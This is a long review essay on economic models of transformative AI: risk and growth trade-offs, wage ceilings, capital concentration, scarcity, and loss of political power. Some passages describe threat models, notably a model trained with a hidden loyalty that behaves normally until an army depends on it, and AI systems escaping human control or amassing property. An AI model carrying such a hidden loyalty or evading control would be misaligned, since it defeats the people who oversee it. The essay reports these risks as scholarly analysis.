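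The planner's spending on safety also changes the result for transition risk. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). If β and γ are both 2, this threshold is 3, compared with 1 without the planner, because the planner responds to a dangerous burst of progress by spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this effect. They model safety as something that covers every experiment at once, like testing sewage for new diseases, but many precautions are more like equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself.

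### Would wealth really buy safety?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. He thinks people have mostly asserted this without a good argument. According to *Summary*, an online digest of one of his papers, he considers Aschenbrenner's early model the best argument available but objects that consumption drives the risk in it. Technology seems a more likely source of the worst dangers. Consuming less would do little to reduce the risk from engineered pathogens, for example.

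Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model avoids the problem. It does in one respect, because the hazard now rises with technology as long as people keep giving up the same share of their possible consumption for safety. But they assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society can always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on protection. They calculate that if β is no larger than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. Thorstad could still question the assumption that spending on protection will always be enough.

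In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate β from work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who think 400 billion dollars of well-chosen spending over a decade could lower the risk in that decade from 1.85 to 1.75 per cent. Spending about 0.06 per cent of the world's consumption to cut the risk by about a twentieth implies a β of roughly 87. The estimate covers only the first and cheapest precautions against known dangers, so it is not evidence that spending would also contain a technology nobody has invented yet.

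The same estimate counts against the assumption of good policy. A sensible planner would already have bought protection this cheap, but Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result, but reply that slower progress would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growing rich sooner.

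Competition could cause such a failure. Suppose two companies could each lower the risk from their new system from 20 to 10 per cent by waiting a year. If only one waits, the other releases its system anyway, so the careful company loses the race and the world still faces a 20 per cent risk. *ai risk in race*, a draft student thesis by Currie, replaces the planner with competing teams for this reason. A more valuable future gives a planner a reason to be careful, but under competition it can also add to the danger by raising the reward for finishing first.

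### Safety that arrives by the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that everything that affects the risk speeds up together, and they give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. In the example, technology grows as (1 + *t*)<sup>*k*</sup>, while safety measures on their own timetable multiply the hazard by (1 + *t*)<sup>−2</sup>. If *k* is below 1, safety improves fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. If an acceleration raises *k* above 1, safety no longer improves fast enough, and the chance of survival falls to zero.

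Humanity's chance of survival can take a very long time to fall. With a hazard of 1 per cent in the first year, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent when *k* is 0.5. When *k* is 1.5, the chance of surviving a century is still 83 per cent, but the chance of surviving ten thousand years is only 14 per cent.

This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument better than a high ζ does. Treaties, elections and drug trials don't speed up when AI research does, so a burst of research could bring new dangers forward without bringing the defences forward equally. In the basic version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, vaccines and disease monitoring are part of technology, so they arrive sooner when technology accelerates.

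The economist Li Gan has built models in which safety depends partly on time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a company that has AI able to automate software engineering and is working towards AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all mental work. One part of the hazard grows with every month and another with every advance in ability, while safety research gradually reduces both. At full speed, the work takes 18 months and carries an assumed 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI, a figure Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

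The company can instead put all its computing power into safety research first, and then develop the technology at the original pace up to a year late. In a case where safety research is less productive than Gan's main scenario assumes, the risk falls to 8 per cent because the company uses the delay to learn. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

The company can also become safer without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent while every advance arrives on its original date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's single measure of technology cannot represent this choice well, because it combines protective and dangerous inventions.

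The two approaches differ mainly over whether protection comes from progress in general or from time spent on safety. Both are partly true of AI, since better models can help safety researchers. If they help safety researchers as much as they help the people building the next model, moving faster reduces safety only slightly. But if checking a system still takes months of human work, the case for slowing down is much stronger.

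### How much extinction risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies whether a planner who knows the risk should accept it. In his model, each proportional advance in technology carries the same chance of extinction however quickly it comes (ζ = 1), so the planner chooses only when to stop, not how fast to advance. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, he finds that people who strongly dislike risk should be very cautious about developing AI for economic gain, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

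*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec, 2026), a set of seminar slides, gives figures for a similar choice. A planner chooses between ordinary growth for certain and 30 per cent growth a year with a chance that everyone dies at the start. If the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year and curvature is 1, the gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 45 per cent. If curvature is 2, the limit is about one in 87,000. Raising growth to 40 per cent increases the first limit to 53 per cent but hardly changes the second, because well-being in that case is already close to its ceiling.

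The second limit is so low mainly because of the units. Growiec's formula treats life as worth nothing when consumption is 1, and his tables imply that people start at about 47,000. With curvature 2, a year of life is then worth some 47,000 times a year's consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a factor of four, based on an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019. With a factor of four, Growiec's formulas give acceptable risks of about 67 per cent for curvature 1 and 11 per cent for curvature 2. If the planner also discounts the future much less, at 0.2 per cent a year, the 11 per cent falls to about 2 per cent. Curvature still matters a great deal, but these models do not show that a reasonable planner would refuse a risk of one in 10,000.

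Growiec's case for spending on safety holds up much better. With curvature 1, his planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the lower value of life reduces this only to about 75 per cent. Someone can accept a large risk for an enormous gain and still spend heavily to reduce that risk. Growiec and Prettner (*The Economics of p(doom)*, 2025) also conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They find that if the risk cannot be reduced to zero, a planner may prefer not to develop such AI.

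Jones makes an exception for longer lives. More income adds little to the well-being of someone who is already rich, but more years of life can add a great deal. A person who cared only about their expected years of life would accept a risk of death of up to 50 per cent if AI would give them 80 more good years instead of 40. This calculation leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

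### When to stop waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom starts from the same interest in longer lives and asks when to launch superintelligence. Part of his answer, a rule Gan also uses, is that waiting another month is worthwhile if what researchers learn in that time lowers the danger by more than the wait adds.

Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Someone who has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year before the launch, and cares only about being alive after a successful launch, should wait eight years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and thinks the risk of extinction while waiting is 0.1 per cent a year, should wait 29 years.

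Research may also become more productive when there is a nearly finished system to study. In a version of Bostrom's model with several phases, a late pause can therefore be worth more than an early one, which helps to explain why he prefers a pause just before full deployment. The danger may be concentrated near the end. The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also has a 75 per cent risk at full speed, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. A late pause would avoid much of that danger only if developers recognised in time when to stop and could trust their rivals to stop too.

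## Models of wages, ownership and what stays scarce

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model spends a single pool of income for everyone. In a real economy, most people have to earn their share by working. Other economists have therefore modeled what would happen to wages and who would receive the income that no longer went to workers.

### Why machines have raised wages so far

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that workers had little to fear from machinery, but he changed his mind within two years (Krugman, *Technology, Capital and Skills*, 2026). Over the next two centuries machines took over one task after another and wages still rose enormously, though British wages first stagnated for decades, a period historians call Engels' pause.

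Wages rose partly because machines made the remaining human work more valuable. A mill with power looms still needed people to mend the threads, and each of them kept much more cloth moving than a weaver at a hand loom could. As owners saved and bought more machines, they also had to compete for the people who could run them. New industries created new kinds of work, such as repairing cars and writing software.

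All of this depends on machines being unable to do some of the work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history according to what the economy was short of. Before industrialisation it was short of land, and the population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to stay alive. Industry made it possible to multiply machines much faster than people, so labour became the scarce ingredient, and its average earnings rose about twentyfold in the advanced countries. Korinek writes the output of an industrial economy as

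*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. With AGI and capable robots this becomes

*Y* = *A* *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

where *M* stands for machines that can do anything a person can. Because *M* is added to *L*, an employer who is short of workers can simply build more machines, and labour is never scarcer than they are.

Inventing new jobs would not necessarily help. Korinek and Suh point out in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) that a new job usually combines old skills in a new way. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what she wants, writes it down, reads the result and judges whether it is good enough. People did all of these things long before AI systems existed. If machines can do each part, they can do the new job as soon as someone invents it.

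### A ceiling on pay

If a machine can do an hour's work for $20, employers have no reason to pay a person more than that, unless customers prefer a human. If the machine's cost halves every year, this wage ceiling falls to $10 after one year and to about $0.63 after five.

This need not mean that the worker becomes 97 per cent poorer, because the same machines make goods cheaper. If the price of everything she bought also halved every year, $0.63 would buy what $20 used to buy. But machines cannot make some things cheaper. Suppose she used to spend $18 of each $20 on goods whose prices fall as fast as the machine's cost, and $2 on living space and energy, whose prices stay the same. After five years, the same purchases would cost $2.56, and an hour's pay would cover less than a quarter of them. If she instead kept spending a tenth of her pay on space and energy, she would have as much of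 everything else as before, but only one thirty-second as much space and energy. If the owners of data centres and robot factories also wanted the land and electricity, they would bid up the price and she would have even less.

The example probably exaggerates how long the ceiling would keep falling. A machine that can replace a worker can also do other valuable things, so its owner will not rent it out for less than it could earn elsewhere. Economists need a model of the whole economy to find where wages would settle.

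### How much work has to be left?

Korinek and Suh divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines start with the tasks that need the least computing and move up the ranking. The economy needs some of every task, so a large amount of one is a poor substitute for another.

At first automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and the economy produces more. But as people crowd into fewer tasks, another hour of their work adds less. In one example the economy has ten units of machinery for each worker, and one unit can do as much of an automated task as one worker can. Wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent, and stop falling when machines can do about 91 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent of tasks still require people, but so many people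 are available that labour is worth no more than machinery.

A larger stock of machines postpones the fall in wages because it makes labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and saving, and simulate four versions of it.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
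| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left for people | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

The scenarios differ mainly in whether there is a hardest human task. There may well be one, because the brain can do only so much computing. If so, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no hardest task, wages can rise forever, as long as saving keeps pace with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, faster automation raises long-run wage growth up to the point where machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate wages grow more slowly, and above 18 per cent they collapse.

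In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. Korinek and Suh's settings imply that the wage ends up about 64 per cent below its starting level and stays there. These figures are illustrative, and the dates come from AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess that AGI might take 5 to 20 years. The simulations also hold general technology constant, which partly explains the permanent stagnation. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research as well, wages benefit too. The more robust finding is that wages can rise for a long time and then fall abruptly, so healthy wage growth in the early years of AI would be weak evidence about later wages.

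### The price of replacing a person

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the long run of an economy, assuming that AI systems can eventually do all useful work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and live theatre is probably supplementary. In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, because they cost less than the computing power a machine would need to do it.

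In the long run, a person whose best-paid work machines also do earns

wage = *A* × computing needed to replace the person

where *A* is now the amount of output that one more unit of computing would produce. If it takes a thousand units of computing to do a nurse's job, hiring the nurse frees those thousand units for something else, and she earns what they produce there. People with supplementary work to themselves earn less than this formula gives, since otherwise machines would replace them too. So wages stay above zero. They also stop rising, while output keeps growing with the supply of computing.

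Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo calculates that it cannot exceed people's share of the total computing done by people and machines. He estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and uses a 2023 estimate of about 10<sup>21</sup> for all the world's computers combined. On those figures, eight billion brains still do at least 8,000 times as much computing as all the machines, so labour's share might not collapse for some time after AGI arrived. It would fall sooner if good software could match people with less computing than a brain uses. Once machines did a hundred times as much computing as people, labour would receive less than 1 per cent of income.

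Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group would earn no less than before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AGI and go on producing as they used to, so nobody could hire them away for less than they earned there. This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's model, in which workers lose almost two thirds of their wages.

The two results agree. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power and has no other equipment. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse is exactly what people would earn if they had no machines. Today's workers earn more than that because they use a lot of equipment. To keep their old wages, the people in the zone would have to rent equipment at the new price, and in Korinek and Suh's simulation the return on capital roughly triples. They would also need land and energy. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if the zone has to compete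 with the AGI economy for other scarce resources, although he thinks AGI would help to expand their supply. The guarantee is therefore only that workers will be no worse off than people with no machines, provided they still have somewhere to live and work.

Even if total wages rose, some workers could lose badly during the transition. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once. People whose skills machines cannot yet copy then earn large temporary wage premiums, which they lose suddenly when the last of their tasks is automated.

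### Gains from trade without a living wage

Economists often reply to fears about automation with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and should spend it where its lead is greatest. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe a common version of the argument in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. An AGI might still trade with people, since its own time has other uses.

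Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can draft 1 contract or cook 2 meals. The machine is 100 times as fast at contracts but only 10 times as fast at cooking, so the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. If an hour of machine time costs $1, she can earn up to 10 cents an hour by cooking and only 1 cent by drafting contracts. Cooking is the best job available to her, and both sides gain from the exchange. But if a day's food and rent cost $5, she would have to work 50 hours to pay for them.

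The principle of comparative advantage implies only that people are better off with trade than without it. People with no land to grow food on would starve without trade, so they could still starve with it. Paul Crowley, a computer security researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, asks why anyone would employ him if a model did everything better and for less than the cost of his food.

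People would not necessarily have any occupation to themselves, either. In the textbook example, each country specialises in one product. But when one side is very large, as the machines would be here, it makes both products and its own costs set their prices. Restrepo makes this point about AGI, and it is why the machine's cost limits the cook's pay.

### Who would own the machines

Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so its total income rises sharply even when its wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers what would follow if nearly all income came from capital.

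Trammell and Patel begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A hammer is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, so as the rich accumulated capital, they drove down its returns and drove up wages. If robots can do the work, that correction disappears. Two fortunes that start equal and grow by 10 and 8 per cent a year differ by a factor of six after a century, and wages would no longer help close the gap.

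Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth paid the same return, income inequality would rise to about 0.75. The highest figure ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect a figure nearer 0.95, because poorer households own mainly houses, which contribute little to an automated economy. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent.

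The gap between rich and poor countries could also become permanent. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by bringing in equipment and know-how for workers who had too little of either. If machines no longer need workers, investors have no particular reason to send the machines where labour is cheap.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share is plausible but a share of 100 per cent is a "knife-edge". He argues that it would require either machines that substitute perfectly for people or capital that accumulates forever. Savers stop adding capital once its return after depreciation falls below perhaps 3 to 5 per cent. Shortages of land would lower the return, and rapid progress would raise the return savers need by making last year's machines obsolete. On his account, the capital share could settle at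 60 or 70 per cent, and labour would still matter.

The point about obsolescence is sound, but how much it matters depends on how productive the machines are. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30 per cent of their value each year. In Korinek and Suh's model, capital produces half its own value each year after full automation, so depreciation of 30 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent they assume, would cut growth from 18 to 8 per cent a year but would not stop accumulation.

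Shortages of land would probably not protect workers either. In another version of their model, Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of income. Capital eventually stops accumulating, as Albrecht expects. But wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25, even though only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks are automated each year and some always remain. This happens because labour had stayed scarce only while capital grew quickly, and the shortage slows that growth. That version also leaves out inventions that save land. Still, it shows that limiting capital's share of income does not protect labour, because the difference can go to landowners.

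Trammell and Patel's argument is mostly about relative shares, and they allow that wages might be very high in absolute terms. Mowshowitz doubts that inequality is a problem in itself if everyone is rich, healthy and secure. He would happily live on a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies. But he accepts that people without capital or valuable labour would die unless someone supported them. A small tax would be enough to support them in such a rich economy, if someone were able and willing to collect it.

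### What would stay scarce

John Maynard Keynes made the best-known early forecast of abundance. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that people might need to work only 15 hours a week. He called the unemployment caused by new machines a "temporary phase of maladjustment". Income per person in Britain and the United States has already risen at least fourfold. People have longer holidays and retirements than in 1930, but a full-time job still usually takes 35 to 40 hours a week.

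Keynes expected people to satisfy their basic needs and then take much of the remaining gain as free time. Instead they bought more, including many things that nobody could have bought in 1930. His forecast is also a poor guide to full automation because it assumed that higher real wages would lead people to work less. Under the wage ceiling, people would work less because employers no longer wanted them, so they would have free time without the income to enjoy it.

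He did see that people's desire to be above their neighbours has no natural limit. Fred Hirsch developed this idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), using the term "positional goods" for things that are valuable partly because other people cannot have them, such as a house with the best view in town or a degree from the most selective university. Machines could build a million identical houses, but only one family could have the best view. Trammell and Patel make the same point about the world's most beautiful beach, whose price immensely rich people might bid up while ignoring a million ordinary houses around Kansas City.

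Human attention may also stay scarce. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas points to goods that people value partly because a human made them. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists human connection, sport, the arts, religion and the oversight of AI as roles that might last. He distinguishes these from barriers to automation that he expects to be temporary, such as laws and the belief that people do the job better. He suggests that the human touch would become the scarce good as machine-made goods became cheaper.

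Demand for human work could matter more than the tiny labour shares suggest. In the hypothetical country whose income rises from 100 to 1,000, total wages began at 60. They would return to that level if 6 per cent of the 1,000 were spent on work that only people could do. Judges, priests and nurses might keep their jobs if people insisted on having a human, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of this "nostalgic" work can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

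How much people would insist on human work is much less clear. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch. Parents probably would not, though many people would pay to watch a human footballer. Sport and the arts tend to pay a few stars extremely well and most others badly, so an economy could spend 6 per cent of its income on human work and still leave most people without a living wage.

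Land and energy are also scarce, but their present share of income is modest. Trammell and Patel put the share of all natural resources at around 5 per cent, with few signs of an increase, and note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A land shortage is therefore unlikely to stop growth early on, though even cheap land would be expensive for a worker whose pay had fallen to 63 cents an hour. In the long run, Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100 per cent if factories and solar panels cover much of the world.

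A growing population could also use up the abundance, as it did before industrialisation. An economy that grows by 18 per cent a year doubles in about four years, far faster than human beings can multiply. Digital minds, however, could be copied in minutes. If people came to regard them as part of the population, their numbers might rise until each had only just enough income to pay for its computing and energy. Equal payments to everyone would not prevent this, and could encourage it by entitling each new copy to a payment. Trammell and Patel note a mild version among humans, in which the future would belong to the families with the most children if governments succeeded in capping inequality.

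### The assumption that people keep what they own

These models generally assume that owners will keep what they own. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mocks this assumption in the title of his essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Kulveit describes two levels of wishful thinking. The first is believing that one's labour will always be valuable. The second is giving up that belief but trusting that one's shares in AI companies will be worth galaxies, because private property will always be sacred and human.

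People could lose their property in several ways. Machines that nobody controlled might ignore the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a legal title in that case to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. A government that no longer depended on its citizens might confiscate what they had. People could also lose nearly everything even if everyone obeyed the law. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems were allowed to own property, the ones instructed to seek the highest return would end up with most of it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, expects new forms of capital to appear faster than human investors can understand them, so that the human share falls towards zero.

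The wage ceiling holds despite this objection because it applies whoever owns the machines, but the objection weakens the advice and reassurance that people draw from the models. Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone who wants a share of the future should start accumulating capital early, which is useless if nobody honours their claim to it. Restrepo's zone without AGI would also need secure title to its land.

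Property has survived great economic changes before. Most British landowners kept their estates during industrialisation, even as wealth and eventually power moved to manufacturers. But the judges and soldiers who upheld their titles were people who depended on the same society as the owners. If machines did that work too, the value of a title would depend entirely on whoever commanded the machines.

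## Arguments about political power when labour loses its value

A modern state needs workers, taxpayers, officials, judges and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. People who are needed can ask for something in return. Several writers argue that automation would end this bargaining power, and that ordinary people would then lose their say in government as well as their wages.

### The vote as a concession

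These writers share the premise that states and firms have served ordinary people partly because they needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. Governments that wanted a skilled workforce had a reason to build schools, and governments that relied on mass armies had a reason to extend political rights. Such dependence can end, as it did with the samurai, whom Carvalho (2025) mentions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. Their skill with the sword had given them a high place in Japanese society, which they lost in the nineteenth century once conscripted peasants with rifles could beat them.

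In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned part of this premise into a theory of why a rich elite would let poorer people vote, knowing that the new voters would tax it. They argued that the elite feared a revolt and that only extending the vote could make its promise to redistribute wealth believable.

Suppose a country's landowners receive 100 a year, and a successful revolt would gain everyone else 30 a year. The army can usually stop a revolt, but in one year out of ten a war or a bad harvest weakens it. If the landowners promise to share their income, they have a reason to keep the promise only in years when a revolt could succeed. Even if they hand over everything in those years, the promise is worth only 10 a year on average, so people would do better to revolt. Giving people the vote solves this problem because it lets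 them tax the landowners every year, including the years when a revolt would fail.

If the army were weak every other year, the promise could be worth up to 50 a year, and the landowners could keep power just by paying. So the theory predicts that people gain the vote when their power is temporary.

It also predicts that the elite will concede nothing if repression costs less than reform. A general strike would cost the owners of fully automated factories nothing, and machine police would make repression cheap. People who already have the vote would keep it unless somebody took it away. But in a later book Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites overthrow democracies when the taxes they expect to pay exceed the cost of a coup. Automation could raise those expected taxes, because people without wages would vote for larger transfers, and it could lower the cost of a coup, because a coup with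 automated forces would need fewer supporters.

Fear of revolt does not explain every extension of political rights. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 after years of petitions, though nobody expected them to overthrow the government. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives three reasons why states treat people better than they did a few centuries ago: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth, and the state's interest in a free and productive population. Automation would increase wealth and has no obvious effect on the moral ideas. It directly threatens only the state's interest, so the danger depends on how much that interest contributed to the better treatment.

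### Gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues say people keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly without intending to, because the systems run on human work. A customer can buy coffee because she earned money by doing something useful, and because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted to earn money too. If machines do the work, money stops flowing to people like her, and businesses have less reason to sell what she wants.

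People could lose political power even if no AI system seeks it. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to one that lets AI systems decide in seconds. A lonely person prefers an AI companion that is always patient. Each choice makes sense to whoever makes it, and companies and states that refuse to rely on AI risk falling behind.

The state's revenue comes increasingly from AI companies, so it has less reason to help people become productive. Automated surveillance lets it anticipate and prevent protests. AI systems draft laws that are too complicated for people to follow without AI help. Elections continue, but politicians ask the systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

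Until now, an ideology has needed living people to hold it, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed people.

Institutions can normally correct one another. A government can break up a monopoly, and a protest movement can change a government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would protect people if labour lost its value, because institutions can also use their influence over one another to do harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. An automated company could likewise spend its profits on lobbying for looser rules, automate further, and then have more to spend on lobbying.

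Using a working institution to fix a failing one can also weaken the working one. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If voters respond by giving themselves more direct control over the state, policy depends more on their beliefs, which AI systems increasingly shape. The incentive to replace people also affects the economy, the state and culture at the same time, so people cannot count on any of them continuing to work well enough to fix the others.

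People might end up rich but without influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They might also become unable to afford land, energy and food. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment and think it could end in extinction. The argument supports relative disempowerment much better, because a small share of the output of an economy that rich would keep everyone alive. They describe how people could lose even that share, but give little reason to think it likely.

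*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this argument and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating catastrophe for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A financial crash, a wave of strikes or a ban could interrupt that progress.

### AI income as oil income

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to exploit, a few companies and governments control them, and they bring in money whether or not the population is educated. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a rentier state.

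Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government that taxes wages can raise its revenue by building schools, roads and fair courts. Educated citizens earn more, pay more tax and are better able to make demands, including ones that cost the government money. Software companies offer free meals for a similar reason, to keep staff who could leave. Once AI does the work, spending on schools and meals no longer brings a return. The government cuts its spending, and people become poorer and less able to threaten those in power. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

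Some argue that people's preference for human workers will not necessarily protect jobs. Parents may always want a human teacher, but a government with no use for educated workers may not pay for the school.

Drago and Laine expect the curse to be worse than oil's because AI could replace the human soldiers and officials that oil states still need. AI also would not run out, whereas rulers who know that their oil will run out have a reason to develop other industries. They add that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind rivals that did not.

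This last point is weaker than it looks, because competition would threaten people's share of the new wealth much more than their survival. Suppose two automated countries reinvest everything they produce and grow by 18 per cent a year, until one of them begins paying its people 6 per cent of its output. If the payments then stay fixed in real terms, that country never falls more than 6 per cent behind the other. If the payments grow with output, its economy is 17 per cent smaller than the other's after 20 years and 37 per cent smaller after 50.

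The comparison with oil also has exceptions. Drago and Laine think a state can escape the curse through good institutions or by developing industries that employ people. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, but they warn that few countries are as well governed. Rulers of several Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared revolts, but Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to remove that fear. Political scientists still dispute whether oil makes governments worse at all. Even if it does, the countries that look most likely to build AGI did not begin as poor dictatorships. The large exception is China, which is no longer poor but has never been a democracy.

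### Taking power with machines

Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone planning it. Other writers worry that a few people would take power deliberately, using machines to do the work that earlier plotters needed willing helpers for.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a coup in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could demand AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal, and use them to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse. Developers could train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally until the army depends on it. Or a small group inside a company or government could keep the best systems to itself and use them to design weapons, carry out cyberattacks and plan a political strategy that nobody else could match.

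Carvalho describes one way AI companies could gain political power, beginning in the market. Governments eager for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt the companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to take over other industries, such as energy and logistics, and governments draw the companies into the security state. The companies could then deny a whole country access to systems it cannot work without. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, with the power to strike held by the owners of the machines instead of workers.

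Carvalho argues that once the rich no longer depend on other people's work, they would have no reason to support a basic income and some reason to undo public education. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also thinks output could shrink in this scenario, because people who expect to be unable to compete with machines may stop learning skills.

Automated forces might also make a coup harder. Drago and Laine note that fewer people would have to agree to an attack, but that rules written in code could restrain a commander more tightly than custom restrains soldiers. Threats that might make a young conscript fire on a crowd would be less likely to work on a drone programmed to require a judge's approval, though much depends on who can change the code.

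A coup also requires much less automation than the scenarios in the other two arguments. The plotters have to replace only the people whose refusal would stop them, and they could do this while most of the population still had jobs.

### People whose labour already has little value

Rich countries already support millions of people who do no paid work. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. If states helped only people who earned them money, they would have ended these payments long ago.

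Trammell and Ho also explain how such transfers could last. A rich person who cheats on their taxes faces courts funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because the courts would pursue them too if they stopped. Nobody gains by being the first to stop, so this equilibrium can continue even if the people who receive the money have nothing to offer.

However, the same reasoning would support many other arrangements, including one where the rich enforce one another's property rights and pay nothing to anyone else. Trammell and Ho imagine a world where people who own robots give money away only because each expects the others to stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't. They accept that a shock, or a new bargain among the owners, could end the payments, and they understand why people want a stronger guarantee. Among other things, they suggest a device that would let each citizen switch off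 some machinery, much as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike.

Pensioners are the most familiar of the groups mentioned, and probably the least convincing example. They vote, often in greater numbers than the young. Most paid taxes for decades and regard their pensions as earned. Younger workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them, and partly because they would otherwise have to look after their parents.

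People born with severe disabilities are a better test. Many have never had a job, and they are too few to decide an election. States support them anyway, though often poorly. But they have relatives who vote, and any worker might become disabled, so voters back the payments out of self-interest as well as compassion.

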